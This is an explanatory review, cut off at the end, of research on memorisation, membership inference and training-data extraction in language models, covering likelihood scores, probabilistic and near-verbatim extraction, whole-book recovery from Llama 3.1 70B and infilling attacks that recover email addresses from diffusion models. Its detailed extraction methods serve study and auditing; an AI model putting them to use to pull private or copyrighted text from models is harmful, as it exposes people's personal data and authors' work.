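# Memorisation and training-data extraction in large language models: token likelihoods as evidence of training exposure

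## Token probabilities, memorisation and membership: the basic concepts

A large language model is a neural network that takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers train the network to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, much of it scraped from the web. Most of what the model learns is general, such as grammar, facts and the conventions of a genre. For some passages, though, it assigns such high probabilities to the original wording that it can reproduce the passage word for word. Researchers call this memorisation, and they call the recovery of such passages training-data extraction. Membership inference is the related problem of working out from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data, which developers often do not disclose.

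Whether a text was in a model's training data matters for copyright and privacy. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) counts more than one hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI, and scraped web pages contain people's phone numbers and addresses. It also matters when comparing models, because a model that trained on the questions of a benchmark (a standard test set) gets a score that overstates its ability. This problem is called benchmark contamination.

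### From next-token probabilities to a score for a whole text

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example in which a model continues the words "So long and thanks for". With the vocabulary cut down to four words, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. These are conditional token probabilities, which depend on the preceding words and so change with each word added.

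To score a finished text, one runs it through the model and reads off, at each position, the probability of the token that actually comes next. The chain rule then gives the probability of the whole:

P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

A single pass through the network is enough to compute the token probabilities of a given text, without the model generating anything (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026, *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*).

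Products of many numbers below one get very small, so in practice people add logarithms instead. The sum is the log-likelihood of the text. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one extra nat makes a text about 2.72 times as probable. Dividing by the number of tokens gives a mean per token, which allows comparison between long and short texts. With its sign flipped, that mean is the loss, the quantity that training drives down. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss:

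perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × log P(w₁ … wₙ))

A perplexity of 20 means that the model gave the actual tokens a geometric mean probability of one in twenty, so a lower perplexity means better prediction. Perplexities from two models are hard to compare if the models split text into tokens differently.

The numbers below are invented for illustration. They show a model before and after it trains on the sentence "The ferry to Arran leaves at dawn", with each word counted as one token.

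| Token | Probability before | Log (nats) | Probability after | Log (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The | 0.05 | −3.00 | 0.05 | −3.00 |
| ferry | 0.001 | −6.91 | 0.002 | −6.21 |
| to | 0.20 | −1.61 | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| Arran | 0.01 | −4.61 | 0.08 | −2.53 |
| leaves | 0.10 | −2.30 | 0.20 | −1.61 |
| at | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| dawn | 0.02 | −3.91 | 0.10 | −2.30 |
| Whole sentence | 10⁻¹⁰ | −23.03 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | −17.73 |

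The sentence has become 200 times as probable. Its mean log-likelihood has risen from −3.29 to −2.53 nats per token, and its perplexity has fallen from 26.8 to 12.6. About 70% of the gain comes from "Arran" and "dawn", the two words that are hardest to predict from the rest of the sentence. A word like "at" was already likely, so its probability had little room to rise.

Training once on a text changes a real model's probabilities far less than this. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) re-ran an official training stage of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, with chosen documents inserted. One exposure raised a document's log-likelihood by an average of 0.0221 nats per token. At that rate, the ferry sentence would become about 17% more probable, rather than 200 times more probable.

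### Why training raises the score, and why ordinary text scores high anyway

At each position in a training text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. The training procedure always supplies the true preceding tokens, whatever the model would have predicted (teacher forcing). It averages the losses and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average. Lowering the loss on a text therefore raises the text's probability, so we would expect training to leave a trace in the likelihoods.

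A model uses the same weights to predict every sentence, so an update that makes "The ferry to Arran leaves at dawn" more probable also tends to raise the probability of other sentences about ferries, islands and timetables. This is how a model can predict text it never trained on, and it is the main obstacle to using likelihoods as evidence of training.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the same model gives "The train to London leaves at noon" a perplexity of 7.4, without ever having trained on that sentence. A rule that flags everything below a perplexity of 10 would wrongly flag the London sentence and miss the Arran sentence, which the model did train on. Wu and Cao (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models*, object to perplexity tests in general because a good model also predicts unseen text well, which leads to many false positives. The differences between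 texts are also much larger than the effect of a single exposure. Over a thousand tokens, a gain of 0.0221 nats per token comes to about 22 nats, while two documents of that length with perplexities of 10 and 15, an unremarkable difference, are about 405 nats apart.

A model can reproduce a short passage exactly without having memorised it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, gave OLMo 2 32B the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it produced the next ten tokens exactly. It did this about 24% as often for passages from after its training cutoff as for passages in its training data. A study of only the training passages would have counted every match as memorisation.

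One way to correct for predictability is to divide the probability of a continuation given its opening by its probability without the opening. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) uses this ratio. Low-scoring examples tend to read as natural English, such as a few lines of dialogue from a novel, while URLs, heavy formatting, niche topics and boilerplate score high. The boilerplate includes companies' terms and conditions, which appear verbatim in many places on the web. Other methods compare the text with similar text from outside the training data, or subtract the score a reference model gives it. Ideally, the reference model had the same training except for the text in question.

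### Decoding: from probabilities to output

A model's weights fix the token probabilities, but the output also depends on the decoding rule, which picks a token at each step. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so "So long and thanks for" always continues with "all". Sampling picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so "all" comes up 44% of the time. Top-k decoding keeps only the k most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to one, and then samples. With k = 2, the probability of "all" rises to 57%, "the" gets the other 43%, and "your" can no longer occur.

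The generation probability of a continuation is the product of its token probabilities after the decoding rule is applied, so it falls quickly with length. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) calculate that if every token has a probability of 90%, a 50-token continuation comes out exactly right about 0.5% of the time, and a 100-token continuation about 0.0027% of the time. A long passage therefore has an appreciable generation probability only if nearly every token in it is close to certain. Lemley and Cooper give an example from Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's open-weight model. Prompted with "Mr. and Mrs. Durs" under greedy decoding, it continues with the text of the first Harry Potter book, and the top token at each step has a very large share of the probability.

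Such experiments usually split a passage into a prefix, which serves as the prompt, and a suffix, which the model should produce. They suit base models, which have had only the next-token training described above and continue whatever text they get. Assistants such as ChatGPT have also been fine-tuned on instructions and answers, then trained with reinforcement learning or a similar method to favour the responses people prefer. After this post-training, an assistant given half a paragraph may well reply to it instead of finishing it.

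### Memorisation, extraction and regurgitation

In lawsuits and in research papers alike, people have used "memorisation" for several different things. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, separate them by how the text comes out:

- Extraction: a user sets out to make the model generate an exact or near-exact copy of a piece of training data, and succeeds.
- Regurgitation: the model generates such a copy, whether or not the user wanted one.
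- Memorisation: someone could reconstruct such a copy from the model by any means at all, prompting included.

On this account, memorisation is a property of the weights that arises during training. The other two are events that happen when somebody runs the model. Machine-learning researchers mostly leave the user's intentions aside and use "extraction" for any successful recovery of memorised text through prompting. They also tend to define memorisation as the model giving a specific training text a higher probability than the text's general predictability can explain.

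A model that regurgitates training text must have memorised it, since the text has to come from somewhere, but a model can also memorise text without regurgitating it. Cooper and Grimmelmann offer Google Books as an imperfect analogy. Google's database holds complete scans of the books, but the search page permanently withholds one page in every ten.

Text that a model reproduces can come from the prompt as well as from the model. The economist Tyler Cowen mocked the *New York Times*'s suit against OpenAI by suggesting that a toothpick contains today's *Times* article, if it is measured precisely enough and the right code turns the measurements into letters. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that the article would be in the code, not the toothpick. The *Times*'s examples are different because ChatGPT continued the articles with text that was not in the prompts.

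They illustrate the point by asking ChatGPT to repeat the opening monologue of *Star Trek*, which was probably in its training data, and then a parody about spices and a diner, which they had just written. ChatGPT repeated both. Cooper and colleagues ran the same test on OLMo 2 32B Instruct with 3,000 training sequences and 3,000 others. The model repeated the two groups at essentially the same rate, so the test gives no information about memorisation.

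When an assistant's search tool fetches a news article, the article's text goes into the model's input, and a word-for-word quotation in the answer may be copied from there. Such a quotation would look identical to text regurgitated from the weights. To attribute it to the weights, a tester has to switch the tool off or inspect everything that went into the input.

### What follows from what

Three claims are easy to confuse: that a model predicts a text well, that it has memorised the text, and that the text was in its training data.

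A model can only memorise text it trained on, though the training copy may have been a near-duplicate, such as the same article on another site with different punctuation. Good prediction doesn't imply memorisation or training, because a model can also predict some unseen text well, as in the London train example. Memorisation doesn't strictly require good prediction either. Training can raise the probability of a very odd string far above that of any comparable unseen text, yet leave it tiny in absolute terms. Deciding how far above is enough requires calibrating a threshold on comparable unseen text.

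A text can also be in a model's training data without the model having memorised it. Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of pirated books that several developers are known to have used for training. By their measure, most of the models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part.

For the same reason, a failed extraction does not show that a text was absent from the training data. The model may have trained on the text but kept too little of it to reproduce. Or it may have memorised the text, but the tester used the wrong prompt or took too few samples. Longer prefixes bring out passages that shorter ones miss, and repeated sampling can produce a passage that a single greedy run does not. Niu and colleagues' hypothesis test has the same asymmetry. Its null hypothesis is that the document was not in the training data, which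 strong enough evidence can reject but weak evidence cannot confirm.

### Error rates

A membership test gives each text a score and flags the texts above a threshold. Suppose the score is mean log-likelihood, and an evaluator tries the test on nine texts, knowing which are members (texts that were in the training data). The four members score −2.1, −2.4, −2.6 and −3.0. The five non-members score −2.2, −2.8, −3.1, −3.3 and −3.5.

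With the threshold at −2.7, the test flags three of the four members (a true-positive rate of 75%) and one of the five non-members (a false-positive rate of 20%). Raising the threshold to −2.15 removes the false positive but leaves only one member flagged, so the true-positive rate drops to 25%.

The AUC (the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate) summarises performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen member scores above a randomly chosen non-member. Here the member scores higher in 16 of the 4 × 5 = 20 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.80, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

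A test can have a respectable AUC and still be nearly useless for judging individual documents. In the OLMo 2 experiment, the most favourable comparison scored each document against a model that no outside auditor would have, one from an otherwise identical run without the inserted documents. Banaei and colleagues report an AUC of 0.767 for this comparison, but it caught only 3.8% of members when a single threshold was set to flag 1% of non-members. At those rates, testing 1,000 documents of which 100 are members would flag, on average, about four members and nine non-members, so most of the accusations would be wrong.

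### What the auditor has to work with

Membership is easiest to determine when the training corpus is open, since this is mostly a matter of searching it, but a search finds only the kinds of overlap it looks for. Banaei and colleagues checked that their test documents were new to OLMo 2 by searching 8.3 tebibytes of training data for verbatim overlaps of at least 40 words. They note that this search may have missed shorter or heavily paraphrased overlaps.

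An auditor who has a model's weights but not its training corpus, as with Llama and most other open-weight models, can compute the probability of any token in any text, choose the decoding rule, and calculate generation probabilities exactly without sampling. Some interfaces to closed models also return token probabilities, which are enough to compute log-likelihood and perplexity, but a few scores in the Min-K% family need the model's full distribution over possible next tokens at each position. The usual labels for access do not separate these cases well. Niu and colleagues call their setting black-box although their auditor gets the probability of every token, while elsewhere the term can suggest that the auditor sees only text output. Wu and Cao reserve "gray-box" for an auditor who can query the model and also holds part of the training data.

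Most users of a commercial assistant see only its text output. An auditor with the same access has to prompt repeatedly and count how often a given continuation appears. A continuation with a generation probability of 0.1% appears about once in a thousand tries. The auditor is also testing a whole product rather than the model alone. Lemley and Cooper note that such products usually process the prompt or filter the output, so users may never get a passage that the underlying model has memorised.

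## Extraction from open models: how much text can be recovered word for word

Anyone who has a model's weights, and a copy of some of the text it trained on, can test directly how much of that text the model reproduces. The usual test has four steps:

1. Take a passage of 100 tokens from the training data.
2. Give the model the first 50 tokens, the prefix, as its prompt.
3. Let the model generate 50 more tokens with greedy decoding.
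4. Compare the output with the passage's own last 50 tokens, the suffix. If all 50 match, count the passage as extracted.

Researchers call this discoverable extraction, and the extraction rate is the share of passages that the model reproduces exactly. The test measures what the model has memorised. It is impractical for stealing text because the tester must already have the passage. In their study of 200 books, Cooper and colleagues point out that extracting a whole book this way would require supplying half of it as prompts.

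The length of the suffix matters because short matches happen by chance, as when OLMo 2 32B matched ten tokens of Wikipedia text it had not seen. *How much more extraction risk do we find* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026), a plain-language account of the method, describes 50 tokens as the shortest output that the field tends to accept as evidence. But the developers of Pythia, a family of open models, used a prefix and a suffix of 32 tokens each.

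### The early results

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) recovered hundreds of training sequences word for word from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, using only queries to the model. Some of the sequences were rare or sensitive.

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2023) measured what affects the extraction rate. They prompted models with prefixes of 50 to 500 tokens and counted a passage as extracted if the model reproduced the next 50 tokens. Larger models reproduced more text, and passages that recur in the training data were extracted more often. Longer prefixes also recovered passages that shorter ones had missed, an effect the researchers named the discoverability phenomenon.

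These patterns have held up. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) ran the standard test on 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, a collection of company email in Pythia's training data. Greedy decoding extracted 0.76% of them from Pythia 1B, 1.3% from Pythia 2.8B and 3.07% from Pythia 12B (the number in each name is the model's count of adjustable weights, in billions). Phone numbers that appear more often in the training data were also extracted more often. This is a correlation, and text that people copy a lot may differ from other text in other ways. Only a controlled experiment can rule out those differences as the cause.

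The biggest change in later work was to the scoring. The greedy test gives one yes-or-no result per passage, and a single token can change that result.

### From a yes or no to a probability

Hayes and colleagues show how this happens with a passage from Pythia 12B. For the first 36 tokens of the suffix, the model's top choice was the original token. At the next position the original token ranked second, so greedy decoding picked a different one and never returned to the original text. The passage therefore fails the greedy test, even though every remaining token would have been the top choice if the model had picked the second-ranked token there. When the model samples from its 40 most probable tokens at each step, it reproduces the whole suffix word for word 16.2% of the time.

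They propose measuring that percentage directly. It is the generation probability of the suffix, given the prefix:

p = P(s₁ | prefix) × P(s₂ | prefix, s₁) × … × P(s₅₀ | prefix, s₁ … s₄₉)

Under top-k decoding with k = 40, p is zero if any token of the true suffix is not among the model's 40 most likely tokens at its position.

Computing p takes a single pass over the prefix and the true suffix. Cooper and colleagues found this quicker than the greedy test, which generates the output one token at a time.

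If p is the chance of success in one attempt, 1 − p is the chance of failure, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To reach a 95% chance of success, n must be at least log(0.05) / log(1 − p). Small differences in the token probabilities cause very large differences in n. The table assumes a 50-token suffix in which every token has the same probability.

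| Probability of each token | Generation probability p | Attempts for a 95% chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.871 | 0.001 | 2,995 |
| 0.90 | 0.005 | 580 |
| 0.95 | 0.077 | 38 |
| 0.99 | 0.605 | 4 |

Hayes and colleagues checked the formula on 250 Wikipedia passages by generating 1,000 continuations of each from Pythia 6.9B. The observed success rates matched the calculated ones.

Repeated random sampling can extract passages that greedy decoding never will. For Pythia 2.8B on the Enron emails, 9.04% of passages had some chance of being extracted this way, about seven times the greedy rate. For Pythia 12B, the share was 16.07%, about five times the greedy rate. Carlini and colleagues argued against random sampling in extraction tests because it favours novel wording and so makes a match less likely. This is a good reason to avoid it if the tester gets only one attempt.

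Those figures are loose upper bounds because they count every passage whose suffix stays within the top 40 tokens throughout, including some that would take an impractical number of attempts to extract. For someone who makes only a few attempts, the greedy rate overstates how much they would extract. If a passage counts only when it has at least an even chance of appearing, Pythia 2.8B needs more than 17 attempts per passage to reach the greedy rate of 1.3%, and more than 169 if the required chance is 99.9%.

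The choice of measure can reverse a comparison between models. Pythia 1B has a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, which is similar in size and was trained on the same corpus. But GPT-Neo has the higher probabilistic rate at every number of attempts that Hayes and colleagues tested.

p needs a minimum value because, with enough attempts, a model will eventually produce some text it hasn't memorised. Hayes and colleagues compared the Enron passages with spam emails that were not in the training data. With 500,000 attempts per passage, 4.4% of the Enron passages had a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 0.3% of the spam passages. The comparison is rough because spam and office email are different kinds of writing, but the gap is wide. In the books study, Cooper and colleagues used a much higher minimum, p = 0.1%. A suffix meets it only if its tokens have an average (geometric mean) probability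 of at least about 87% (first row of the table).

### Counting near misses

An exact match is still a strict requirement. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Llama 1 13B, an early open-weight model from Meta. Prompted with the start of the sentence in *The Great Gatsby* about Tom and Daisy being careless people, the model produced a greedy continuation that differed from the novel only by ending with an ellipsis instead of a full stop. The standard test scores this as a failure.

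One fix is to allow a few edits. The edit distance (or Levenshtein distance) between two texts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Counted in tokens, the version with the ellipsis is one edit away from the original and has a probability of 14.8%. The exact text has a probability of 14.3%, and a third version, two edits away, has 6.7%. These add up to a 35.8% chance that the model produces the sentence or something very close to it, and other near-copies would increase that chance.

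The near-verbatim probability is the sum of the probabilities of all suffixes within a chosen edit distance of the original. This sum is impractical to compute directly because there are so many suffixes. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a 50-token suffix, allowing only two substitutions gives more than a trillion, and insertions and deletions add many more. Each would need its own pass through the model. Most have a probability close to zero, but there is no way to know which ones without computing their probabilities.

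Sampling avoids the enumeration but also takes a lot of compute. If the near-verbatim probability is 1%, it takes about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one near-copy. Reliably estimating a probability of 0.1% takes about 100,000 samples for each passage.

Cooper and colleagues' solution is a version of beam search, a decoding method that follows several promising continuations at once:

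1. Start from the prefix and keep up to 20 partial continuations at any time.
2. Extend each one by each of its 40 most probable next tokens, which gives up to 800 candidates, and calculate every candidate's exact probability under top-k decoding.
3. Keep the 20 most probable candidates and go back to step 2.
4. At the last token, keep all 800. Discard those that are too many edits away from the original and add up the probabilities of the rest.

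The sum is a lower bound on the near-verbatim probability, because each term is the exact probability of a different near-copy and the search may have dropped others. The method relies on memorised text being so probable that the search tends to keep its near-copies each time it discards candidates. It takes about as much compute as drawing 20 samples per passage. For one *Gatsby* passage in Llama 2 7B, with up to five edits allowed, the bound was 89.4% of the estimate from 10,000 samples.

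The exact probabilistic test extracts 1.42% of Wikipedia passages in the training data of OLMo 2 32B, and the near-verbatim test extracts 2.57%, about 80% more. For some passages in the study, allowing edits raises the extraction probability from zero to over 85%. This can happen when one token of the original, perhaps a punctuation mark, is not among the model's 40 most likely next tokens. The model can then never generate the exact text, but it generates a version with a different mark most of the time. Allowing edits also gives ordinary predictable text more ways to match, so the near-verbatim test needs its own check against text the model was not trained on.

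### Two hundred books, window by window

All the rates so far are averages over passages from many documents. The books study, which Cooper and colleagues first posted in 2025 and have since extended, measured rates for individual books instead. They took 200 books from Books3, 100 at random and 100 chosen by hand to include bestsellers, obscure academic works and books by writers who were suing Meta.

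For each book, the researchers took the first 100 tokens, split them into a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix, and calculated the probability p that the model would generate the suffix when given the prefix. They then moved forward 10 characters and repeated this until the end of the book. *The Great Gatsby*, with 270,870 characters, gives about 27,000 of these 100-token windows. The windows overlap heavily because nobody outside the companies knows where the books were split for training, and a passage may be much easier to extract from one starting point than from another.

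They summarise a book by its coverage, the share of its characters that fall inside at least one suffix with p above a threshold. The table gives the coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta.

| Model | Book | p at least 1% | p at least 10% | p at least 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
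| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

All three models were trained on Books3, which includes both novels. At the study's standard threshold of 0.1%, Llama 3.1 70B covers about 96.3% of *Harry Potter*. The same procedure found only the copyright notice and some popular quotations in books published in 2025, after the model's training cutoff.

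Most of the 200 books are closer to *Sandman Slim*, with coverage below 2% in both Llama 1 65B and Llama 3.1 70B, though many have more than 10%. The books with high coverage are often famous. Coverage of *The Alchemist*, one of the books picked at random, is about 49.1% for Llama 3.1 70B, but 3.9% for DeepSeek V1 67B and 5.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B, two models of similar size from other developers.

Newer Llama models usually memorise more of a given book than older ones of similar size. Larger models usually memorise more than smaller ones, as Carlini and colleagues found, but individual books can be exceptions. At the 50% threshold, Pythia 12B covers twice as much of *Sandman Slim* as Llama 3.1 70B.

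Coverage also depends on the length of the prefix. Llama 3.1 70B covers about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with a 50-token prefix and nearly 80% with an 800-token prefix. The standard test can therefore miss a lot of memorised text when it gives a low figure. However, some passages of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* never passed the threshold, even with 800-token prefixes.

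A model may have learned a passage from a source other than the book itself. The seven largest models have all memorised the same two passages of *Beloved*, which contain famous quotations that many websites repeat. Even Phi 4, which Microsoft did not train on whole copyrighted books, reproduces some of the well-known lines quoted in Coates's book, including verses from the King James Bible and part of a speech by Barack Obama. Extraction shows that the words were somewhere in the training data, but high coverage of a few famous passages is poor evidence that the whole book was.

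### Extracting a whole book at once

High coverage means the pieces can be extracted one by one, with the true text supplied as the prompt each time. The model may still not be able to continue from one piece to the next by itself, because a single wrong word might lead it away from the original text.

Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B the words "Mr. and Mrs. D" from the first line of *Harry Potter*. They then generated the text 50 tokens at a time with beam search, using the model's output as the prompt for the next 50. Once the 3,000-token context window was full, the oldest text dropped out, and the window then contained only the model's own output.

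Cooper and colleagues had to intervene only when the model stopped at the end of a chapter, which it tended to do. They then replaced its stop signal with the heading of the next chapter. The result was a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book. It scored 0.992 on a measure of word-by-word similarity where 1 is a perfect match, and most of the differences were in details such as spacing and capital letters. The result is repeatable because beam search involves no randomness. It is an extreme case, as Cooper and colleagues say, and most of the books in the study are much less well memorised.

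### Why an average says little about one book

Cooper and colleagues also ran the older kind of test on random passages from thousands of Books3 titles. Llama 3.1 70B had the highest extraction rate of the models tested, at about 0.6%, but it has memorised effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*.

These results are compatible because different distributions of memorised text can produce the same average. Books3 contains nearly 200,000 books. If they were all the same length, a model that had memorised 1,200 of them completely and nothing of the others would have an extraction rate of 0.6%, and so would a model that had memorised 0.6% of every book. For the owner of a particular book, the two cases are very different, and the only way to tell them apart is to test that book.

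However, coverage and extraction rates are not directly comparable. A character counts as covered if any suffix containing it passes the threshold, and with a step of 10 characters, about 20 suffixes contain each character. The extraction rate for random passages tests each passage only once. Coverage will therefore be higher for the same book, though this could hardly explain the gap between 0.6% and nearly full coverage.

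### What comes before the prefix

In the standard test the prefix is the whole prompt, but real prompts often contain other text, such as instructions or documents that a search tool fetches. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) tested whether the added text makes a difference, using 50,000 random web passages and three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They calculated the probability of each 32-token suffix three times: with the prefix alone, with a related document before the prefix, and with an unrelated document before it.

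Many passages were extractable under all three conditions, and their number grew as the prefix lengthened from 32 to 64 and 128 tokens. Nearly all the passages that changed status had started close to the threshold. Adding a document moved passages below the threshold more often than above it, which fits earlier findings that retrieval reduces leakage on average. But some passages became extractable only when the prompt included another document, so a test with bare prefixes would miss them.

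Satvaty and colleagues define "extractable" much more broadly than the books study does. They count a suffix if its log-probability is above −16. In natural logarithms, this is a generation probability of about one in nine million, compared with one in a thousand for the books, and an average token probability of only about 61%. Predictable boilerplate could reach that without being memorised. The passages that crossed the threshold may therefore include much text that no user would ever see reproduced, and the more useful result is that the strongly memorised passages did not cross it.

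### Diffusion language models

The prefix-and-suffix test suits models that write from left to right. Diffusion language models instead start from a text in which some or all tokens are masked, and fill in the masked positions over multiple steps, in any order and often several at a time. They can use the text after a gap as well as the text before it.

*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extends the probabilistic test to these models. The tester masks any chosen set of tokens and calculates the chance that the model restores all of them exactly. This chance depends on how many steps the model takes to fill the gaps. If it fills two gaps in the same step, it chooses each token without seeing the other, whereas in separate steps the first correct token can help it predict the second. Luo and colleagues prove that, for a fixed order of filling,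 using finer steps never lowers the chance of exact recovery, provided that additional correct context never makes the remaining tokens less likely. In their experiments, more steps produced more exact recoveries.

A diffusion model and an ordinary left-to-right model, each with 1.1 billion parameters, were trained on the same data and then on one pass over the Enron emails. For each of 3,000 email addresses in those emails, the models were given the 100 tokens before the address. The ordinary model had at least an even chance of producing each of 213 addresses within 10,000 attempts. For the diffusion model, the count was 16 when it filled in one token per step and zero when it filled in everything at once. The count for LLaDA-8B, a larger diffusion model, went from 9 to 179.

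This result favours diffusion models, but the test gave them only the text before the address. Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, argue that this underestimates the risk, because these models can also use the text after a gap to fill it in. They revealed 50 tokens of each 100-token passage and varied which 50. Revealing the first 25 and the last 25 extracted up to three times as many passages word for word as revealing the first 50.

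They also considered someone who has a redacted copy of the training data, with only the email addresses or phone numbers blacked out. Asking the diffusion models to fill in those gaps recovered 2.5 to 4.5 times as many addresses and numbers as prompting with a prefix. LLaDA-8B recovered 40.5% of the email addresses, while Llama 2 7B, a left-to-right model prompted with prefixes and decoded greedily, recovered 35.9%. The comparison somewhat favours LLaDA, which was given all the surrounding text. When Wang and Asokan let the attack on Llama also use the text after the gap, by generating several candidates and ranking them by how well the rest of the passage fits, Llama again recovered more than LLaDA.

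The original training data of LLaDA and Dream, the other diffusion model Wang and Asokan tested, is not public, so all of these figures come from text that the researchers added by fine-tuning. Wang and Asokan trained on theirs five times so that there would be something to extract. The results are good evidence about how the position of the revealed tokens affects extraction, but they provide little evidence about how much a diffusion model retains from its original training.

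## Comparisons with unseen text: when reproduction counts as memorisation

A language model can complete a passage word for word even when its training data contained no exact copy of it. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained a model, collected passages that it could complete word for word, deleted every exact copy of those passages from the training data, and trained a new model from scratch on the rest. The new model still completed about 40% of the deleted passages. This result challenges the use of a word-for-word match as proof of memorisation in extraction tests, which usually start from text that was in the training data.

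### What survives deletion

Liu and colleagues trained models of 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters, with the GPT-2 architecture, on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. To find passages to delete, they took the first 50 tokens of every training document, prompted the model with the first 25, and checked whether greedy decoding produced the other 25. The 1.6-billion-parameter model completed 151,598 passages this way.

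How much text to delete depends on what counts as a copy. Developers often identify copies by their shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. Meta, for example, used n = 8 when it checked Llama 3 for benchmark contamination. With n = 50, Liu and colleagues deleted only exact copies of whole passages, about 0.05% of the corpus. With n = 5, they deleted every 50-token stretch that shared five consecutive tokens with any passage. This removed about 31% of the corpus, and the retrained model still completed about 1% of the passages.

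The surviving passages help explain these results. Two came from the same genealogy site and contain the same questions about a family's origin and coat of arms, one for the McSweeney family and the other for the Ragsdale family. If only the exact McSweeney text is missing from the training data, the model can still learn the template from pages about other surnames and take the name from the prompt. Other surviving passages included study-guide citations, library catalogue notices, and slide-show transcripts that begin by repeating their own title.

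Liu and colleagues searched the original training data for near-copies of a few randomly chosen surviving passages, and found near-copies of each. As they deleted more aggressively, the surviving passages shifted towards simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. Liu and colleagues found no case in which the model produced a distinctive passage without either a near-copy or an obvious pattern to follow.

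The 40% is a share of passages that an earlier model had already completed, so it does not estimate how often a model completes unseen text in general. A 25-token suffix is also half the usual length.

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the exact-copy version of the experiment while retraining OLMo 2 1B on 210 billion tokens. They picked 1,000 passages that a checkpoint of the original model could complete, and replaced every exact copy in the training data with other text. The retrained model still completed 74.4% of the passages, although an appendix says only that the figure was above 60%. Many of the passages the original checkpoint had memorised were software licences, and others were boilerplate, such as a family-history site's message to people with a given surname. Text like this has many near-copies, and a corpus six times as large as the first study's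 probably contains more of them, which may explain the higher share.

Liu and colleagues also deliberately made near-copies. They took texts of about 1,000 characters that were too recent for the models to have trained on, including a *New York Times* article about the sprinter Noah Lyles and a Google blog post about a quantum chip. They made 2,000 damaged versions of each text and fine-tuned models on them. One method replaced about half the tokens with random ones. Another randomly switched letters between upper and lower case, which can change nearly every token. Both methods worked well, and even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could complete one text word for word after training on versions with half the tokens replaced. Cutting a text into 25-token pieces and surrounding them with random tokens mostly failed. A dishonest developer could use such methods to train on benchmark questions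 without leaving anything for an n-gram search to find.

### The "repeat after me" problem

The passages that survived in Liu and colleagues' study were either near-copies of training text or easy to predict. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues propose counting a near-copy in the training data as a copy, and correcting for predictability by running the same extraction procedure on matched text from outside the training data. A passage then counts as memorised only if its generation probability is higher than would be expected from the results on the matched text.

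The "repeat after me" test on OLMo 2 32B Instruct shows why the unseen text is necessary. The model repeated 70.1% of the 3,000 training passages and 70.6% of the 3,000 unseen ones. Without the second figure, the first would look like a very high extraction rate.

The same problem can affect methods that people use in practice. In 2024 Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed that a model has memorised a text if a computer search can find a shorter prompt that makes the model produce it. One of their examples was the ice-hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take." Cooper and colleagues ran a slightly modified version of the search on Llama 2 13B and found a 14-token prompt for this 17-token sentence. They also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, years after the model's training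 cutoff. That prompt contained several words from the remark. Llama 2 may well have memorised the Gretzky line, but passing this test is not enough to show it.

### Setting the threshold

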